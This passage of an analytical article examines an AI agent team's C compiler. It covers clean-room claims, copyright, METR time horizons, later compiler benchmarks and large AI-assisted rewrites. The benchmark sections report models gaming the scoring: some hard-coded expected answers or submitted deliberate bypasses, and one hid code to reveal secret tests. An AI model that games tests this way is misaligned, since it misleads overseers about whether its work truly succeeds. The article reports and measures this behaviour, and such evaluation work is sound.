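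Sanfilippo also tried a stricter procedure on a smaller program, an emulator of the Z80, a processor used in 1980s home computers. One Claude session collected documentation from the internet. He then deleted that session, so that any source code it had found would not carry over, and had a new one write the emulator offline from the documents. The new session finished in 20 to 30 minutes without further prompts, and the emulator passed two demanding test programs. Separate Claude and Codex sessions, told that the code was probably stolen, compared it with the major Z80 emulators and found no evidence of copying. This procedure is closer to the two-team method, although the same trained model still wrote the code.

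Defenders of the experiment also note that earlier models had seen much the same internet. Opus 4.5 could write a compiler that passed large test suites but not one that compiled any large real project, so having compilers in the training data is not enough. On Hacker News, gmueckl replied that newer models might simply store and recall their training data better. But recall alone does not explain why the agents needed two weeks of testing and debugging.

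### Learning, copying and copyright

Lattner finds it "ridiculous" to criticise CCC for learning from earlier compilers, since he learned from GCC when he built Clang. Sanfilippo adds that programmers often download several existing implementations, read them closely and take strong inspiration from them without copying them word for word. This is a good answer to the charge that Claude cheated, but it doesn't justify calling CCC a clean-room implementation, because, as the commenter hmry observed, Clang's developers do not call Clang one. An accurate description of CCC would have been "written offline in Rust".

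The label matters mainly because of copyright. GCC's licence requires anyone who distributes a work derived from it to use the same licence, so no one could simply release a close translation of GCC's code under different terms. But copyright protects the particular expression in a program, not the ideas behind it. In *Computer Associates v. Altai*, as Moumoula and colleagues recount, the court compared two programs only after setting aside the elements dictated by efficiency or outside constraints. Borrowing the idea of Mem2Reg is therefore very different from translating LLVM's code for it. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026) similarly argues that a model's ability to reproduce training data is a technical fact that does not by itself establish copying in the legal sense.

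A dispute over chardet, a Python library that detects a text file's character encoding, soon raised the same problem. In March 2026 its maintainer, Dan Blanchard, released a version rewritten with Claude under a more permissive licence. Mark Pilgrim, who wrote the original, objected that Blanchard had long worked with the old code. Blanchard admitted that the rewrite had not been strictly separated from the old code, but argued that separation is only a means to an independent result, and reported that the new code was at most 1.29% similar to the old. Willison found both sides credible but leaned towards accepting the rewrite. He added that Claude had very probably trained on chardet, which complicated the matter.

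Whether such training rules out a clean room is still unsettled. Mandel, Choksi and colleagues (2026) write in *Cheap Reverse Engineering and What It Will Do* that without disclosure of training data, every AI clean room "may be at least a little dirty". Richard Fontana, who co-wrote the old licence in the chardet case, saw no basis for applying it to the new version, because as far as he knew nobody had identified protected expression that survived there. The published complaints about CCC do not set a protected passage beside its copy either. They point to familiar names, shared edge cases and unspecified headers.

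## What the result says about AI's ability to do long projects

Carlini concluded from the experiment that agent teams "show the possibility of implementing entire, complex projects autonomously". To get from one compiler to long projects in general takes three premises:

- Writing a C compiler is a long project for people.
- The agents completed it.
- An AI that can write a C compiler can probably do other long projects too.

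The agents completed a working compiler, but it is slow and had basic bugs, and the agents depended on tests and a harness that Carlini supplied. The length of the job is fairly easy to establish. Most of the disagreement is about how far the result generalises.

### How long a compiler takes a person

Regehr supports his six-month judgment with the experience of George Necula, who wrote a C front end (the part of a compiler that reads source code and works out what it means) called CIL. Necula expected to finish in two weeks, but a year later he was still fixing bugs. C turned out to have many "dark corners", especially in programs written for GCC and in the Linux source code. CCC has to handle the same code and also generate processor instructions.

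Others thought the job was smaller. The Hacker News commenter cardanome said that any decent programmer could write a toy C compiler in a few weeks or months, though toy compilers don't build Linux, and offered to write a better compiler than Claude's for $19,000. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 20 long software tasks that includes a smaller C compiler, estimates that each task would take an expert 40 to 400 hours. None of these figures measures the work in CCC, but even the low ones suggest that a C compiler takes weeks to write.

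### Earlier Claude models on the same task

The Opus 4 models before Opus 4.5 could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but built no large project, and Opus 4.6 produced one that built Linux. Carlini had not expected this to be "anywhere near possible so early in 2026".

The evidence for this progression is weak. Anthropic has published the code and history of the Opus 4.6 run, but no record of the earlier attempts. Carlini doesn't say how often he tried each model, how much he spent, or whether the earlier models also had sixteen agents and the GCC oracle. The oracle matters most, because even Opus 4.6 was stuck on the kernel until he added it. If Opus 4.5 never had it, the harness explains part of the difference between the two models' results. Anthropic also chose the task and reported on a single project, so outsiders can't tell whether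 it tried others that went worse.

Carlini thought the compiler had "nearly reached the limits of Opus's abilities", as new features kept breaking old ones.

Regehr's repairs suggest that CCC's code was not the main obstacle. He had half expected Codex's patches to turn the compiler into a mess, but the fixes held up in his overnight tests. However, each fix was small and guided by a short failing program. A 16-bit code generator is a much larger addition, and an agent can't learn how to design one from a short failing program.

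### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has a more systematic way to measure the length of tasks a model can do. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals to do most of its tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in their successful attempts. An agent attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that relates its success rate to task length. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's 50% time horizon.

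The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish a task several times faster than people do.

METR added Opus 4.5 to its results in December 2025, with a 50% horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes. The next month, in a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) stressed that the 95% confidence interval was wide, from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. A review on emptysqua.re of METR's research gives a figure of around 12 hours for Opus 4.6. The increase fits Carlini's account of the two models. But the interval for Opus 4.5 includes 12 hours, and in March METR corrected a mistake that had affected its measurements, so the two figures may not be strictly comparable.

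According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR estimated that the best public models of early 2026 had a 50% chance of success on tasks of about 12 hours and an 80% chance on tasks of about an hour and a half. That seems hard to reconcile with a project that could take a programmer more than six months. On METR's curve, each doubling of task length divides the odds of success by the same factor. The odds fall from four to one at 1.5 hours to even at 12 hours, so three doublings divide them by four. Six months of work is about 1,000 hours, or another 6.4 doublings, which gives a success rate of about 5%. This is only a rough illustration, since METR considered its measurements unreliable above 16 hours.

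Carlini and METR measured different things, so his success doesn't show that METR's curve is wrong. METR gives an agent a fixed task with limits on time and tokens, and repeats the test. Carlini reported one run, in which sixteen agents worked across nearly 2,000 sessions while he improved the harness, and nobody timed a person on the same job.

METR also doesn't count work as long if people could easily divide it up. It treats a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Much of the work on CCC was of this kind, because each agent could pick a different failing test. Compiling the kernel was closer to METR's typical long task, in which someone debugs a complex system and each fix reveals a new problem. The agents stalled there until Carlini found a way to divide the work.

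### Whether a compiler is a special case

Many of the sceptics on Hacker News accepted that CCC was impressive but doubted that it was much evidence of how AI would do on other software. One of them, dwaite, struggled to think of anything with a more formal specification, more published implementations or more public tests than a C compiler. dwaite argued that people building something new could not give an AI a tenth of that guidance.

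CCC's faults support this objection, since the compiler is weak in areas its tests don't cover, such as speed and error reporting. HarHarVeryFunny wondered whether the assembler was poor for the same reason, because the agents may have had no test suite for it. Their late start on it could also be the cause.

A second objection, from the commenter thesz, was that the compiler was an "in distribution" test, meaning that it resembled examples in the model's training data. thesz proposed a Linux-capable C compiler in the obscure language J as a better test. Rudybega replied that only GCC and LLVM could handle the kernel and that neither was written in Rust. This is a good answer to the claim that Claude merely copied a toy compiler, but it is less effective against the broader objection. Regehr didn't know of any C compilers in Rust in the training data, but observed that modern models are very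 good at transferring ideas from one programming language to another.

The commenter chamomeal called the result "outrageously cool" but had failed that same day to get Opus to replace some tangled code in a web application, even though it had plenty of examples to follow. This is only one anecdote, but it illustrates why a project's length may be a poor guide to how hard it is for an AI.

PostOnce pointed out that a customer could spend $20,000, get nonsense, and not know until the money was gone. ryanjshaw disagreed, because a developer who starts with tests can see early whether the work is progressing. That is true of a compiler, but it again depends on having good tests before the work begins.

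Nick Desaulniers, who had spent years getting Clang to build Linux, called CCC "a really cool project". He listed four separate milestones: building the kernel, booting it, generating correct code and generating fast code. He accepted, based on Carlini's post, that CCC had reached the first two. Another commenter, MaskRay, got the RISC-V kernel to build but not the x86 one. Desaulniers added that the correctness of generated code was still an open question even for production compilers. He drew no conclusion about other kinds of project.

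### Later attempts at a C compiler

Desai and colleagues turned Carlini's project into a benchmark task with stricter scoring. An agent must write a C compiler in Rust from scratch, using GCC only to assemble and link. It can practise on more than 780 visible tests. The compiler is then scored on roughly 900 programs, including some the agent has never seen, and fails if it gets any result wrong. The scoring also checks that the submission is not a wrapper around GCC or a table of stored answers.

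Thirteen combinations of model and agent software each attempted all 20 of the benchmark's tasks five times. No combination succeeded in more than 30% of its attempts, although the models included Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, both newer than the one Carlini used.

A separate analysis of failures included 70 from the compiler task:

| Main reason for failure | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Ran out of time | 30 |
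| Tried to cheat the scoring | 19 |
| Submitted code that did not work | 15 |
| Stopped too early | 4 |
| Checked its own work poorly | 2 |

In one attempt, Opus 4.7 chose to stop with 778 of 780 visible tests passing. In another, GPT-5.5 gave up on some features of C and hard-coded the expected answers to visible tests, which the anti-cheating checks caught. Across the whole benchmark, GPT-5.5 submitted a deliberate bypass in 26% of its attempts, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 22% and Opus 4.7 in 0.5%, and none of those attempts passed.

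These failures are consistent with Carlini's result. The benchmark's time limits run from two to ten hours, and an average attempt used 27.2 million tokens. Carlini's agents had two weeks and used nearly 80 times as many tokens, or more if his total leaves out cached ones. CCC would probably have failed the benchmark too, since a compiler with a 99% pass rate gets about nine of 900 programs wrong. In some ways the near miss by Opus 4.7 is more impressive than CCC, because it took hours rather than weeks. But it also shows that getting a compiler almost right is much easier than finishing it.

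Cheating is now also a problem for METR. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated its attempts to cheat. In some runs, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the task's secret tests.

*Persistent recursive worlds enable autonomous software evolution* (Huang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to repeating Carlini's experiment. Its agents wrote jcc, another C compiler in Rust, starting from a repository with no code. As in Carlini's run, each agent worked for a limited session and used files to pass on what it had learned. Unlike Carlini's run, this one had manager agents, which divided their jobs by directory, delegated the parts to other agents and reviewed the changes before accepting them.

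The run took 123.4 hours and 1,019 agent sessions. The final repository had 248,989 lines, about 220,000 of them Rust. jcc passed all 220 C programs in c-testsuite and 32 of 36 programs from LLVM's tests. On its first try at 100 Csmith programs, it passed 61, failed to compile 29 and miscompiled 6. The other four timed out under both jcc and Clang. After repairs it passed 93, and the other seven timed out under both compilers. The improved score is weaker evidence than Regehr's overnight runs on new programs, because the agents used the same 100 programs to make the repairs.

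Using the model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, cost $44.38. In February a Hacker News commenter had predicted that falling token prices would cut the cost of a project like CCC from $20,000 to about $1,000 by 2030. jcc was a smaller challenge because it targets only x86 processors. Its larger test programs were SQLite and the compression library LZ4, which are both much smaller than Linux. Even so, a 450-fold difference in cost within one year is striking.

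People had a similar role in both projects. Huang and colleagues wrote the specification, chose the outside test suites, set limits on the agents and started the second of two phases. They also report only one run.

A companion experiment shows why the choice of tests matters. DeepSeek V4 Flash took over a different version of jcc, written by another model, and ended with a perfect score on 1,820 LLVM tests. The list originally had 1,870 tests, and some of those removed had faulty reference outputs or were meant for other processors, but others used features the compiler did not support.

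### Work that is harder to check

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents METR's latest results, from a suite with longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon is comparable with these results, the horizon has more than tripled since February.

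The models did much worse when the task called for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

One explanation is how models are trained. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many solutions and learns from the ones that score well, which is easiest when a computer can do the scoring. The research group Epoch AI found that progress had sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can score solutions, and cautioned that progress on other kinds of task might not have sped up as much. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work,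 and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts with data from inside two AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the time horizons Naam extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Because the comparison uses extrapolated values, it doesn't show that METR's own measurements are wrong, but it does suggest that success on tidy benchmark tasks overstates what the same models can do in ordinary research work.

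The problem also arises within programming. Huang and colleagues used their system to write a renderer for WebGL, a standard for 3D graphics in web browsers. The renderer passed 2,017 of 2,019 conformance test pages, but its images of complete scenes were close enough to the reference images on only 16 of 38 selected pages from one popular graphics library. CCC's success is therefore good evidence about projects where automatic tests cover nearly everything that matters, but much weaker evidence about other projects.

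### Rewrites and proofs

Rewriting an existing program is one of the projects most like building a compiler, because the old version shows what the new one should do. In February, Willison (2026) highlighted the idea in Lattner's review that rewrites and translation were becoming natural work for AI. Several large rewrites soon followed.

In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner described moving about 535,000 lines of the Bun project from the language Zig to Rust in 11 days. He was the only engineer supervising Claude. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, November 2026) reported that GitHub's rewrite of the software behind its Copilot agent took about three and a half months and produced more than 800,000 lines of Rust. One engineer, supported by a team, did most of the directing. The engineer put the AI bill at about $120,000 and estimated that the work would once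 have taken a whole team a year or two.

Both programs are several times the size of CCC, so they extend Carlini's result to larger codebases. They are weaker evidence of autonomy, because an engineer supervised the agents and could correct them. Huang and colleagues' agents worked with less supervision when they rewrote parts of MESA, a program that simulates the evolution of stars, from Fortran into Rust. They finished in 33 hours for $10.64 in model charges. On six numerical workloads, the results matched the original's to within a few parts in a billion. Again, the original program provided the correct results to test against.

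Even when a new program matches an old one on a set of tests, some cases remain untested. Carlini, who used to look for security holes in companies' products, wrote that CCC left him uneasy. He warned that when agents work autonomously, people can easily see tests pass and assume the job is done. He called the possibility of programmers deploying software they had never personally verified "a real concern".

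He later co-authored work on a stronger check, formal proof, in which a computer can verify every step. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had written proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, sometimes after fixing bugs that prevented a proof. Such proofs have traditionally taken people years, and the one for the operating system kernel seL4 took 20 person-years.

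Unlike a test, which covers one input, a proof can cover every input within stated limits. For example, Claude proved that single-threaded test programs for a library for RISC-V chips could not crash with a memory error on any input up to a certain size. The proof doesn't rule out other faults, such as returning wrong answers. For a compiler, the most useful property to prove is that each compiled program behaves as its source code requires. CCC has no proof of this kind, unlike CompCert, the compiler that an expert and a group of agents moved from Rocq to Lean.
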